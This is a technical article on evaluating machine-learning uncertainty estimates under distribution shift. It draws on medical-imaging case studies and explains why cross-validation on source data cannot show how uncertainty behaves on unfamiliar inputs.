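# Testing uncertainty estimates on expected and unexpected inputs, and why cross-validation is not enough

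## Whether a model signals its own errors

An uncertainty estimate is a number, interval or set that a machine-learning model gives with a prediction to show how far a user can trust it. In medicine, driving and other settings where errors cause harm, a person or backup system can step in only when a prediction is flagged as doubtful, so the estimate should show high uncertainty when the prediction is likely to be wrong. Developers commonly check models by cross-validation, which splits one dataset into parts and, for each part, trains a model on the others and tests it on that part. Every test input therefore resembles the training data. To learn how a model behaves on other inputs, evaluators hold out a second test set that differs from the training data in some stated way and compare the model's errors and uncertainty on the two sets.

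### Flagged errors and silent failures

DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London built a system that recommends how urgently a patient needs referral, based on optical coherence tomography scans, which are three-dimensional images of the retina made with reflected near-infrared light. A segmentation network labels the tissue at each point of the scan, and a second network uses the resulting map to make the recommendation. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) reports that 5.5% of the system's recommendations were wrong for 997 patients scanned with the same type of device used for the training data. The error rate was 46.6% for 116 patients scanned with another manufacturer's device.

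The developers had trained five instances of the segmentation network, and on the unfamiliar scans the five produced strongly different tissue maps. A clinician who saw the maps side by side would have had reason to disregard the recommendation. However, De Fauw and colleagues only illustrate the disagreement with an example and do not count how many of the wrong recommendations a threshold on disagreement would have caught. After the developers retrained the segmentation network with 152 scans from the new device added, errors fell to 3.4%. They also tried 61 scans from a third make of scanner, on which the original system made 16.4% errors, so a change of scanner can increase errors by a lot or by fairly little.

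A commercial program for reading mammograms missed cancers without its scores indicating that it might be wrong. The program gives each examination a score from 0 to 100 for its certainty that cancer is present. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran it on 22,673 examinations from a Swiss screening programme and treated every score of 23 or more as suspicious. The program missed 12 of the 33 cancers that screening had found on images from a Philips device, compared with 2 of 62 on a Siemens device and 2 of 20 on a GE device. The median score of the cancers was 28 on the Philips images, against 75 and 74 on the others, and the missed cancers had scores in the usual range for healthy breasts. Lowering the threshold to 16 for the Philips device still left 8 of the 33 undetected. Blum and colleagues suspect that the program was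 trained on few images from this device, but say that image processing or image quality may be the cause. They tested no uncertainty estimate other than the score, so a separate one might have done better.

Missed cancers like these are silent failures, meaning wrong predictions that the uncertainty estimate does not flag. The estimate flags a prediction when the uncertainty is above a threshold chosen beforehand.

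### Common forms of the estimate

A classifier usually gives each possible class a probability, and the simplest estimate is the probability of the class it picks. Entropy uses the whole list of probabilities instead. For $K$ classes with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, the normalised entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c \log p_c .$$

The uncertainty value is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when every class is equally probable. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), a paper on segmenting anatomy in CT and MRI scans, computes this value at every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) over 127 classes.

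A model that predicts a quantity can give a prediction interval, such as "between 3.1 and 3.9 metres" for the distance to a wall. A classifier can give a set of classes instead of just one.

Another common uncertainty estimate is the disagreement between models. A deep ensemble measures it across several networks trained on the same data from different random starts. *IMPACT-Seg* uses five models trained on different folds of the data and measures disagreement as one minus the share of votes for the most popular class. If three models label a voxel as liver and two as stomach, the value is $1 - 3/5 = 0.4$. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of these methods, calls deep ensembles the gold standard for the quality of their uncertainty estimates, though they require training and running several full networks. Monte Carlo dropout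 is a substitute that takes less computation. The user runs one network many times, switching off a different random part of it each time, and measures how much the outputs vary.

### Noise in the data and lack of knowledge

A prediction can be uncertain because the data are noisy or because the model has learned too little. Aleatoric uncertainty is the noise in the observations, which more data of the same kind would not remove. A camera image of a featureless wall contains few clues to the wall's distance, however many such images a network has trained on. Epistemic uncertainty is the model's lack of knowledge, which more training data can reduce. A network trained on scenes with hardly any people has epistemic uncertainty about people.

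Epistemic uncertainty should grow on unfamiliar inputs. Many different settings of a network's weights fit the same training data about equally well. These settings have to give similar answers near the training data, because training penalised each of them for departing from the same correct outputs. No such penalty applied far from the data, so their predictions can diverge there. Ensembles and repeated dropout runs sample a few of these settings and measure how much their predictions differ.

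An aleatoric estimate comes about differently. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, give the network a second output, a noise level $\sigma$ for each prediction, and train it with a loss of the form

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\lVert y - \hat{y}\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2 ,$$

where $y$ is the true value and $\hat{y}$ the predicted one. A large $\sigma$ reduces the penalty for a large error, while the logarithm makes it costly to predict a large $\sigma$ everywhere. The network thus learns where errors tend to be large without any labels for uncertainty. It learns this only from training examples, though, and on unfamiliar inputs $\sigma$ is itself an extrapolation. With $T$ dropout runs, the total variance of a prediction is approximately

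$$\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\hat{y}_t^2 - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\hat{y}_t\Big)^2\right] + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\hat{\sigma}_t^2 .$$

The bracket holds the epistemic part, the spread of the predictions between runs. The remaining term is the average predicted noise.

For classification, the usual measure of total uncertainty is the entropy of the ensemble's averaged probabilities. The average of the members' own entropies counts as aleatoric, and the difference, called mutual information, counts as epistemic. Suppose an ensemble has two networks and there are two classes. If both networks give each class a probability of 0.5, both predictions indicate an ambiguous input, and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one gives class A a probability of 1 and the other gives class B a probability of 1, the averages are still 0.5, but all the uncertainty is epistemic. A single network's class probabilities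 cannot separate these cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) points out that such a network's output includes no uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends partly on the modeller. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the type of model and its inputs. For example, blur in a scan is aleatoric for a model that gets only that scan, but a second scan of the same patient might remove the uncertainty it causes.

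### The early evidence from Kendall and Gal

Kendall and Gal expected that, in deep networks for computer vision, epistemic uncertainty would increase on inputs unlike the training data and aleatoric uncertainty would not. To test this, they trained depth estimation models on Make3D, a set of laser-measured scenes with depths reaching 70 metres or more, and segmentation models on CamVid, a set of road scenes. They then ran each model on test images from the dataset it was trained on and on NYUv2, a set of images of indoor rooms. They repeated the tests with smaller training sets, and the table below gives the results for a quarter of the training images and for all of them.

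| Task | Training data | Test data | Performance | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | error 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Depth | All of Make3D | Make3D | error 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Depth | Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | none given | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| Depth | All of Make3D | NYUv2 | none given | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| Segmentation | Quarter of CamVid | CamVid | overlap 57.2% | 0.106 | 1.96 |
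| Segmentation | All of CamVid | CamVid | overlap 67.5% | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Segmentation | Quarter of CamVid | NYUv2 | none given | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| Segmentation | All of CamVid | NYUv2 | none given | 0.264 | 11.8 |

The values are averages over all pixels, and their units differ between the tasks, so they can only be compared within a task. With full training data, epistemic uncertainty rose from 2.78 to 4.87 for depth and increased almost ninefold for segmentation. The results give weaker support to the claim about aleatoric uncertainty, which stayed about level for depth but more than doubled for segmentation, from 0.111 to 0.264.

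A larger gap is that the results don't include depth errors for the indoor images. Training on all of Make3D instead of a quarter cut the epistemic uncertainty on indoor rooms from 15.0 to 4.87. Without those errors, we can't tell whether the extra images improved the indoor depth estimates or only lowered the uncertainty on bad ones. The fully trained model's 4.87 on unfamiliar rooms is also lower than the quarter-trained model's 7.73 on familiar scenes, so a threshold that suits one model may be useless for another.

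On familiar test images, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty ranked pixels in much the same way. When Kendall and Gal discarded the most uncertain pixels, accuracy on the rest improved along nearly identical curves with either estimate. A test on familiar data alone would have given no reason to prefer the epistemic estimate. *Comparative evaluation of uncertainty estimation and decomposition methods on liver segmentation* reports a similar resemblance in CT scans, where maps of both kinds often highlight the borders of the liver.

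### Expected inputs, unexpected inputs and shift

In-distribution (ID) data, the expected inputs, come from the same source as the training data. Randomly splitting one dataset makes the training and test points exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when their order is shuffled. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data, the unexpected inputs, differ from the training source in a way the evaluator has stated. Stating the difference matters because any two inputs differ in some respect. For the eye-scan system, the stated difference was the make of scanner.

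Inputs can depart from the training source in several ways:

- Covariate shift is a change in which inputs occur, while the relation of input to correct output stays the same. A clinic begins to see older patients, and the same signs still indicate the same diseases.
- Conditional shift is a change in the relation of input to correct output. A hospital tightens its rules for urgent referral, and a scan that once called for a routine appointment now calls for an urgent one.
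- New-class shift is the arrival of inputs whose correct class was absent from training. A patient has a disease that no training scan showed.

The change of eye scanner comes closest to covariate shift, because the images looked different while the diseases and the referral rules stayed the same. Pure conditional shift is harder to notice because the inputs look the same as before, so an estimate computed from the input doesn't reflect the change. Unplanned shifts also occur. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a trial deployment of Google's mammography system at 12 sites revealed a distribution shift, after which the system needed a new threshold.

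### Calibration, coverage and abstention

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated classifier gives 80% confidence to each of 100 diagnoses, about 80 of them are correct. Calibration describes a group of predictions and may not help identify which ones are wrong. A model that gave 90% confidence to every prediction and was right 90% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be the same for correct and incorrect predictions.

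Interval coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the model's prediction intervals. If a model gives 90% intervals for the depth of 1,000 points, about 900 of the true depths should lie within them.

A model abstains when it gives no answer and passes the case to a person or a fallback system. For example, an eye-scan system abstains when it sends a scan to a specialist without a recommendation. This takes up the specialist's time, and many of the cases need no correction. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) estimates that its uncertainty threshold would send about 35 of 100 brain scans for inspection, of which roughly 15 would be true failures and 20 false alarms.

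### Four cases to tell apart

An input can be expected or unexpected, and the model's prediction for it can be right or wrong. The desired behaviour depends on both.

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expected input | Low uncertainty, and the user can rely on the prediction | High uncertainty, and a person reviews the case |
| Unexpected input | Low uncertainty if possible, since a flag costs a needless review | High uncertainty, and a person or fallback system takes over |

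All four cases occur in practice. Some expected inputs get wrong predictions, as when the eye-scan system gave wrong recommendations for 55 of the 997 patients scanned on the familiar device. Unexpected inputs with right predictions can be very common. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* counted failures in 3% of the internal test scans and 5% of the external ones, so an estimate that flagged every external scan would have been wrong about 95% of the time.

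A wrong prediction on an unexpected input is most dangerous when the uncertainty estimate stays low. In *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning*, models trained on slides from one centre separated the diagnoses perfectly on validation slides from that centre. On slides from other centres, their AUC (the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guesswork) fell to between 0.63 and 0.69. A threshold on dropout variance rejected at most 10% of the internal predictions and more than half of the external ones. The higher rejection rate was a warning, but the threshold still accepted a large share of the external predictions, even though the models were unreliable on those slides.

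*Detecting when pre-trained nnU-Net models fail silently for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (Gonzalez, Gotkowski and colleagues, 2021) plots segmentation quality against uncertainty for 35 familiar CT scans and 120 unfamiliar ones from three other datasets. Dropout gave low uncertainty to some unfamiliar scans that the model had segmented badly, so these failures were silent. An estimate based on the distance between the network's internal features for a scan and those for the training scans gave these failures high uncertainty. All the unfamiliar scans that this estimate did not flag had a Dice score (overlap with an expert's outline, from 0 to 1) above 0.6, but it also flagged unfamiliar scans that the model had segmented well. The result depends on a threshold that Gonzalez and colleagues set with only four validation scans.

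Detecting unexpected inputs is therefore a different task from detecting wrong predictions. OOD detection means telling unexpected inputs from expected ones, whether or not the model errs on them. Failure detection means ranking or flagging predictions by how likely they are to be wrong. *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection* completely separated ID from OOD prostate scans with an epistemic measure, and proposed a local uncertainty map as a further step to find errors within the ID scans. Hofman and colleagues found that no single uncertainty measure was best at both tasks. Mutual information did best at OOD detection, while the best measure for deciding when to abstain was the one that matched how the evaluator scored errors. An evaluator who wants to test for silent failures therefore also needs the correct answers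 for the unexpected inputs, because a rise in uncertainty on those inputs does not show which predictions were wrong.

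## What cross-validation measures and what it cannot show

The cheapest supply of correct answers is the labelled data that the developer already has, and cross-validation makes use of it. In the most common version, K-fold cross-validation, the developer takes these steps:

1. Shuffle the $n$ labelled examples and divide them into $K$ folds of equal size.
2. Set one fold aside and train a model on the others.
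3. Use that model to predict each example in the fold set aside, and record a loss, a number that is larger the worse the prediction.
4. Do the same for every other fold, so that each example gets one prediction from a model that did not train on it.
5. Average the $n$ losses.

As a formula, the estimate is

$$\widehat{R}_{\mathrm{CV}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i \in F_k} \ell\big(y_i, \hat{f}_{-k}(x_i)\big),$$

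where $F_k$ is the $k$-th fold, $\hat{f}_{-k}$ is the model trained without it and $\ell$ is the loss. With 500 patients and $K = 5$, each of the five models trains on 400 patients and makes predictions for the other 100.

The loss can also be used to score an uncertainty estimate. If a model gives 90% intervals, the developer can record a loss of 1 when the true value falls outside the interval and 0 when it falls inside. The average loss is then the share of misses and should be close to 0.1. Cross-validation can show that a model's intervals are too narrow, at least on inputs like the training data.

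### What the average refers to

The cross-validation result estimates the expected loss on a new example from the training source. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) states the conditions for this, which are that the examples are independent draws from one population and that the new example comes from the same population. The estimate applies to models trained on as many examples as each fold's model, which is 400 of the 500 patients. Developers usually train the final model on all 500, so it may do slightly better.

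The cross-validation estimate is more informative about the training procedure than about the particular model that a user receives. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, distinguish the error of the model fitted to the data at hand from the average error of models fitted to many datasets from the same population. They studied least-squares linear regression with normally distributed noise of constant variance. They proved that, for any given set of inputs, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's own error. The estimate depends only on the residuals, which are the differences between the observed and fitted values, and in this setting the residuals are independent of the errors in the fitted coefficients. A developer who happened to collect misleading data could not tell from the score. The proof covers only this simple model,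 but other researchers had already observed that the estimate and the fitted model's error are weakly related.

### Why developers use it

Cross-validation makes good use of a small dataset. Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025), in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, explain the difficulty with a standard bound on the precision of a separate test set. For losses between 0 and 1 and a test set of $T$ examples, the measured average is within

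$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2T}}$$

of the true one with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. At 95% probability, this margin is about 14 percentage points for 100 test examples and about 4 for 1,000. A hospital with 500 labelled scans would have to reserve most of them for testing to get a narrow margin, which would leave few for training. Cross-validation tests on all 500 and still trains each model on 400.

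The bound does not apply directly to the combined result, because the models in different folds share training data. Averaging over the folds still helps. McAlinn and Takanashi (2025), in *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation*, show that the average is never more variable than the most variable single fold. K-fold cross-validation also tests every example exactly once, whereas repeated random splits test some examples several times and others never. O'Connell and Speiser proved that this unevenness adds variance.

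The scores on individual folds show how much the result varies between splits. If the error rates on five folds are 4%, 5%, 5%, 6% and 15%, the last fold may contain a group of difficult cases that the developer should look at. O'Connell and Speiser divide the variance of the estimate into split noise, which comes from randomly assigning examples to folds, and sampling variance, which comes from which examples happened to be collected. Repeating the procedure with new shuffles reduces the split noise but not the sampling variance. Both describe variation within one population, so a stable result across folds is not evidence about inputs from elsewhere.

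Developers can also overestimate the precision of cross-validation scores. Each example helps train the models that predict other examples, so the losses are correlated, and a confidence interval that treats them as independent is too narrow. Bates and colleagues simulated a classification task with 90 examples and 1,000 input features, of which only four mattered. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. To miss it only 10% of the time, they would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. Bates and colleagues proposed nested cross-validation, which estimates the variance more accurately and gave approximately correct intervals in many of the cases they tested.

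Researchers disagree about the best value of $K$. A larger $K$ gives each model more training data, but Urrea-Castaño and colleagues expect it to increase the variance and consider 5 or 10 a reasonable compromise. O'Connell and Speiser found that the variance hardly depends on $K$. Under reasonable conditions, the variance is smallest for leave-one-out cross-validation, in which every example is its own fold. McAlinn and Takanashi argue that the best choice depends on the data, the model and the amount of noise in the outcomes. For every value of $K$, the held-out examples come from the same source as the training data.

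### Models that agree on the training source

Cross-validation can distinguish models only by their losses on held-out examples. Suppose two training procedures always produce models that make the same predictions, with the same uncertainty, on every input the data source can generate. Held-out examples come from that source, so both procedures get the same loss on each example and the same score in every fold, however much their models differ on other inputs. Changing the loss, changing the number of folds, reshuffling or collecting more data from the same source would not reveal the difference.

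For example, suppose two models predict a power plant's output in megawatts from the air temperature. The training data cover 0 to 30 °C, and both models make the same predictions at every temperature. Within the training range, both give a standard deviation of 1 megawatt. Above 30 °C, model A keeps the standard deviation at 1 megawatt, while model B adds 0.5 megawatts for each degree above 30. If errors follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the prediction.

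| Air temperature | Standard deviation, A | 95% interval, A | Standard deviation, B | 95% interval, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 1 | ±2.0 | 1 | ±2.0 |
| 30 °C | 1 | ±2.0 | 1 | ±2.0 |
| 35 °C | 1 | ±2.0 | 3.5 | ±6.9 |
| 40 °C | 1 | ±2.0 | 6 | ±11.8 |

On a day at 40 °C, the prediction is wrong by 8 megawatts. The true output is inside B's interval and far outside A's. If the operator reviews every prediction with a standard deviation above 3, they will review B's prediction but not A's, so A's error will go unnoticed. But if the error had been only 1 megawatt, A's narrow interval would have been more useful, and B would have caused a needless review. Cross-validation cannot show which model to prefer, because both get the same score.

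Real training data seldom stop at a sharp boundary, so a few held-out examples may come from the region where the models differ, but often too few to matter. Suppose one day in 1,000 at the plant is hotter than 30 °C. A dataset of 1,000 days then has a 37% chance of containing no such day. If it contains one or two, the developer must choose between A and B based on one or two errors, and those days will probably be only slightly hotter than 30 °C.

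Adding examples of unexpected inputs to the dataset before an ordinary random split does not solve the problem either. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues point out that the model would then train on some examples of each unexpected class, so the class would no longer be unexpected. They therefore keep all examples of such a class in the same fold.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that one training pipeline can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training source but very differently in deployment, with examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, genomics and the prediction of clinical risk from health records. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes a measure of this underspecification, which is roughly the share of all the models available to the developer that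 fit the training and validation data about equally well but make different predictions on OOD inputs. Both papers are about differences in predictions, but models A and B show that the uncertainty can differ even when the predictions are identical.

### Reweighting the folds

A developer who knows what inputs to expect in deployment can give more weight to the held-out examples that resemble them. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiply each held-out loss by the input's probability density in deployment divided by its density in training:

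$$\widehat{R}_{\mathrm{IWCV}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i \in F_k} \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{train}}(x_i)}\,\ell\big(y_i, \hat{f}_{-k}(x_i)\big).$$

Suppose 80% of the patients in the training data are under 60, compared with half of the patients at the clinic that will use the model. Weighted cross-validation gives younger patients a weight of $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and older patients a weight of $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$. If the model is wrong for 5% of younger and 15% of older patients, ordinary cross-validation gives an error rate of $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 15 = 7\%$. The weighted version gives $0.8 \times 0.625 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 2.5 \times 15 = 10\%$, which is the correct rate for the clinic.

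The correction works because the training density cancels. If $L(x)$ is the expected loss at input $x$, then

$$\int \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\, L(x)\, p_{\text{train}}(x)\, dx = \int L(x)\, p_{\text{test}}(x)\, dx .$$

Sugiyama and colleagues used this to prove that the leave-one-out version gives the right answer on average for a model trained on $n-1$ examples. The proof holds for any loss and any type of model.

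They also tested the method in simulations where the developer had to choose a tuning parameter. In the first, they fitted straight lines to noisy points from a curve. The 150 training inputs came from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the test inputs from one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25. Over 1,000 repetitions, choosing the parameter by ordinary cross-validation gave a mean test error of 0.356. The weighted version reduced it to 0.077, close to the 0.069 of the best possible choice. The benefit was smaller in a simulated classification task, where weighting reduced the error rate from 13.2% to 10.8%. On 14 sets of brain recordings from five people, the weighted version led to fewer errors than ordinary cross-validation in three and made no difference in the other 11.

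These simulations had at least some training data in the region where the models were tested. In the curve-fitting task, about 2% of the 150 training inputs (three or four points) exceed 2, the centre of the test distribution. Sugiyama and colleagues call this "weak" extrapolation, and their proof assumes that the density ratio is finite and known.

Reweighting cannot estimate a model's loss in a region where the source has no data. Suppose the power plant will use its model only on days above 30 °C, but all the held-out days were cooler. Their density in deployment is zero, so their weights are zero, and the estimated loss is 0 for both model A and model B. If half the days in deployment are above 30 °C, the estimate includes only the cooler half and is again the same for both models. In practice, developers have to estimate the densities, and a smooth estimate may give large weights to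 days just below 30 °C. The estimated loss then looks plausible, but it reflects the model's performance on those days rather than on hotter ones.

Reweighting also fails under conditional shift. When a hospital tightens its referral rules, the scans stay the same, so all the weights are 1 and the weighted estimate equals the ordinary one, which still scores the model by the old rules. Sensors can change in a similar way. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) uses data from a low-cost air-quality sensor whose response to carbon monoxide changed with winter conditions and the sensor's age. At most 1.6% of the later inputs were outside the earlier range on any single measurement, so comparing inputs gives little indication of the change.

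Even when both conditions hold, a few examples can dominate the result. For a related method that reweights data to set prediction intervals, Lawal and colleagues measure this with the effective sample size,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of example $j$. If 99 of 100 examples have a weight of 0.5 and the remaining one has a weight of 50.5, the effective sample size is about 4. *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2016) notes that the ratio can have a very large variance when some inputs are extremely rare in the source. *Stratified Learning* (2021) adds that the variance of weighted estimates may rise sharply with the number of input features.

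*Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018) shows that the weighted estimate can also have a skewed distribution when samples are small. Most small samples contain none of the rare examples with large weights, so the estimate can be slightly too low most of the time and occasionally far too high. When training a model, developers can reduce the problem by raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1, but this corrects for less of the shift. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), they commonly choose the power by importance-weighted cross-validation, so the choice still depends on the full weights.

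The method also requires a sample of deployment inputs in advance, though the inputs do not need labels. For the brain recordings, Sugiyama and colleagues estimated the test density from the first half of the same session that supplied the test data. A developer has no such sample of unforeseen inputs.

### Whether tuning on the source carries over

Lawal and colleagues tested whether settings that do well on source data also do well under shift. They compared 12 methods for making prediction intervals on seven engineering datasets. Each dataset had test data from the source, from a mild shift that overlapped with it, and from a hard shift to conditions with little or no training data.

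They searched for better settings for eight of the methods. In each run, they held out a fifth of the source training data, tried several settings, and kept the one with the best score on the held-out part. The score combined the width of the intervals with a penalty for true values outside them. Like K-fold cross-validation, this single split measured performance on new data from the source. They then retrained the model with the chosen settings and compared it on the test sets with one using default settings.

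Eight methods, seven datasets and five random seeds gave 280 cases for each type of test data. The table shows how well the improvement on the held-out source data predicted the improvement on the test data. A Spearman correlation of 1 means both improvements rank the cases in the same order, and one near 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

| Test data | Spearman correlation | Cases in which tuning beat the defaults |
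|---|---|---|
| Same source | 0.33 | 59% |
| Mild shift | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard shift | 0.04 | 49% |

Under hard shift, the tuned settings were about as likely to be worse than the defaults as better. Tuning still had large effects in individual cases, and the Gaussian process, one of the 12 methods, shows why. A function called the kernel controls how quickly the method's intervals widen with distance from the training data, so choosing a kernel is much like choosing between models A and B.

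In a dataset on the wear of a ship's gas turbine, the hard shift was to speeds above those in training. The default kernel gave intervals that contained all the true values, but they were twice as wide as the whole range of values in the dataset. A different kernel did better in validation on source data, but it reduced coverage to 80%. In a version of the method that adjusts the intervals using held-out source data, the same change reduced coverage from 100% to 54%. In a dataset on the heating of buildings, where the hard shift was to larger windows, changing the kernel raised that version's coverage from 25% to 72%. Nothing in the source data showed whether changing the kernel would raise or lower coverage after the shift.

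The correlations of 0.33 and 0.40 are modest, so validation on source data was only a rough guide even where it helped. The 280 cases also come from just seven datasets, and repeated runs on one dataset tend to give similar results, so they are weaker evidence than 280 independent cases would be. Lawal and colleagues tried only eight settings for most methods, and they acknowledge that a larger search could change individual results. Their hard shifts include both extrapolation and changes in the relation between input and output, so we cannot tell from the correlation of 0.04 how much each contributes. Still, the argument about models A and B would lead us to expect a correlation near zero when the test inputs lie outside the source data.

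### Reusing the fold models as an ensemble

Cross-validation produces $K$ trained models, which can make predictions for any input. Five models of the power plant, each trained with a different fold left out, might give different predictions at 40 °C, and their disagreement could serve as a warning. Comparing them takes little extra computation. nnU-Net, a widely used framework for segmenting medical images, trains five fold models by default and averages their predictions.

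Each member of such a fold ensemble trains without a different part of the data, whereas the members of a deep ensemble all train on the same data. Suppose three of 100 training scans show a rare tumour, and all three are in the same fold. The model trained without that fold was trained on no examples of the tumour and may disagree with the other four models. This disagreement comes partly from the split, since a model trained on all 100 scans would have had the three examples.

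Researchers often confuse fold ensembles with deep ensembles. In *Lost in the Folds*, Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026) examined 14 papers on uncertainty in medical image segmentation and found that seven used a fold ensemble but called it a deep ensemble. Three others used fold ensembles and described them correctly, three used true deep ensembles, and one combined models trained with different loss functions.

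Kirscher and colleagues then compared the fold ensemble with the deep ensemble on three datasets in which several experts had outlined each image. The datasets contained 19 MRI scans of the pelvis, 89 CT scans of the abdomen and 749 photographs of the retina. For the fold ensemble, they trained five nnU-Net models, each on a different 80% of the training images. For the deep ensemble, they trained five on all of the training images with different random seeds. They used the same network and training schedule for both ensembles and tested them on separate images. A fold ensemble needs separate test images even for expected inputs, because every training image was used to train four of its five models.

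The table gives their results on in-distribution test images, with all values multiplied by 100. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Remaining risk is the average segmentation error on the cases left as the evaluator removes the most uncertain ones step by step.

| Measure | Ensemble | Pelvic MRI | Abdominal CT | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice score (higher is better) | Fold | 84.6 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
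| Dice score (higher is better) | Deep | 85.2 | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | Fold | 19.3 | 19.6 | 19.9 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | Deep | 16.7 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Remaining risk (lower is better) | Fold | 9.7 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Remaining risk (lower is better) | Deep | 9.3 | 4.4 | 5.5 |

The deep ensembles segmented the images about as well as the fold ensembles and were better calibrated on all three datasets. Kirscher and colleagues also conclude that deep ensembles are better at detecting failures, but the differences in remaining risk are small, and they mark none as statistically significant on any dataset. On the CT scans and retinal photographs, the fold ensemble's uncertainty was slightly better at matching the places where experts disagreed. Each member of the deep ensemble had 25% more training images than a fold model, so the comparison does not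 separate the effect of training every member on the same data from the effect of training on more data.

As unexpected inputs, Kirscher and colleagues held out 4 MRI patients from another site, 23 CT scans with cysts that altered the outlines of organs, and 95 retinal photographs from another eye centre. The deep ensemble's calibration error was 2.5 points lower on the MRI scans, 1.5 lower on the CT scans and 0.8 lower on the retinal photographs, but only the difference for the CT scans was statistically significant. Its remaining risk was 2.6 points lower on the MRI scans, 0.2 lower on the CT scans and 4.3 higher on the retinal photographs, and none of these differences was significant. Kirscher and colleagues conclude that the two types of ensemble are about equally robust to these shifts. But the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, because it had so few MRI patients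 and the confidence interval for the retinal photographs runs from 11.7 points worse to 0.3 better.

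## How the unexpected test set is built

An evaluator can take unexpected inputs from a second dataset, corrupt ordinary inputs, split the existing data by the value of a measured variable, or hold out some of its classes, sites or periods. These methods produce different kinds of shift, so an uncertainty estimate that does well on one test set may do badly on another.

### A simple case: houses near the ocean

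Bigi, Chong and colleagues (2024), in *A prediction rigidity formalism for low-cost uncertainties in trained neural networks*, cut one dataset in two to test an uncertainty estimate that they compute from a network's last layer. They used the California housing dataset, a standard collection for predicting house prices. One of its features, which they describe as distance from the ocean, has two clusters of values, so most houses clearly belong to one group or the other. They took these steps:

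1. Divide the data into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.
2. Rescale the distance so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.
3. Discard every training and validation house with a value below −0.3.
4. Train the network and calibrate its uncertainty using only the houses that remain.
5. Divide the test houses at −0.3 and compare errors with uncertainty on each side.

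The test houses above −0.3 are the expected inputs and those below are the unexpected ones. The predicted errors were notably larger for the coastal houses and matched the actual errors well in both groups. Leaving the coastal houses out of step 4 was essential, because calibrating on them would have fitted the uncertainty to the errors the test was meant to measure.

The cut depends only on a feature that the network receives, so it doesn't change the price for any given set of features. The result is covariate shift, but the network still has to extrapolate. If an extra bedroom adds more to the price by the sea than inland, the training data doesn't show this.

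A cut can mislead when other features change along with the chosen one. If coastal houses are also older, the uncertainty may rise because of their age. The position of the cut also matters, because a threshold in the middle of a cluster would put nearly identical houses in both sets. The test covers only one direction of change, and a network trained on the coast and tested inland might do worse.

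### Second datasets, held-out classes and held-out combinations

The easiest way to build an unexpected test set is often to take a second dataset. Kendall and Gal trained models on outdoor scenes and tested them on pictures of indoor rooms, and the Covid-19 study took its unfamiliar scans from three other datasets. The two sources usually differ in many ways, so the shift may combine new kinds of input, new classes and different labelling rules. The test shows whether uncertainty rises on the new data, but not which difference caused the rise, which could be image resolution or file compression rather than content. If the second dataset lacks labels that fit the model's task, the evaluator can test OOD detection but cannot measure errors.

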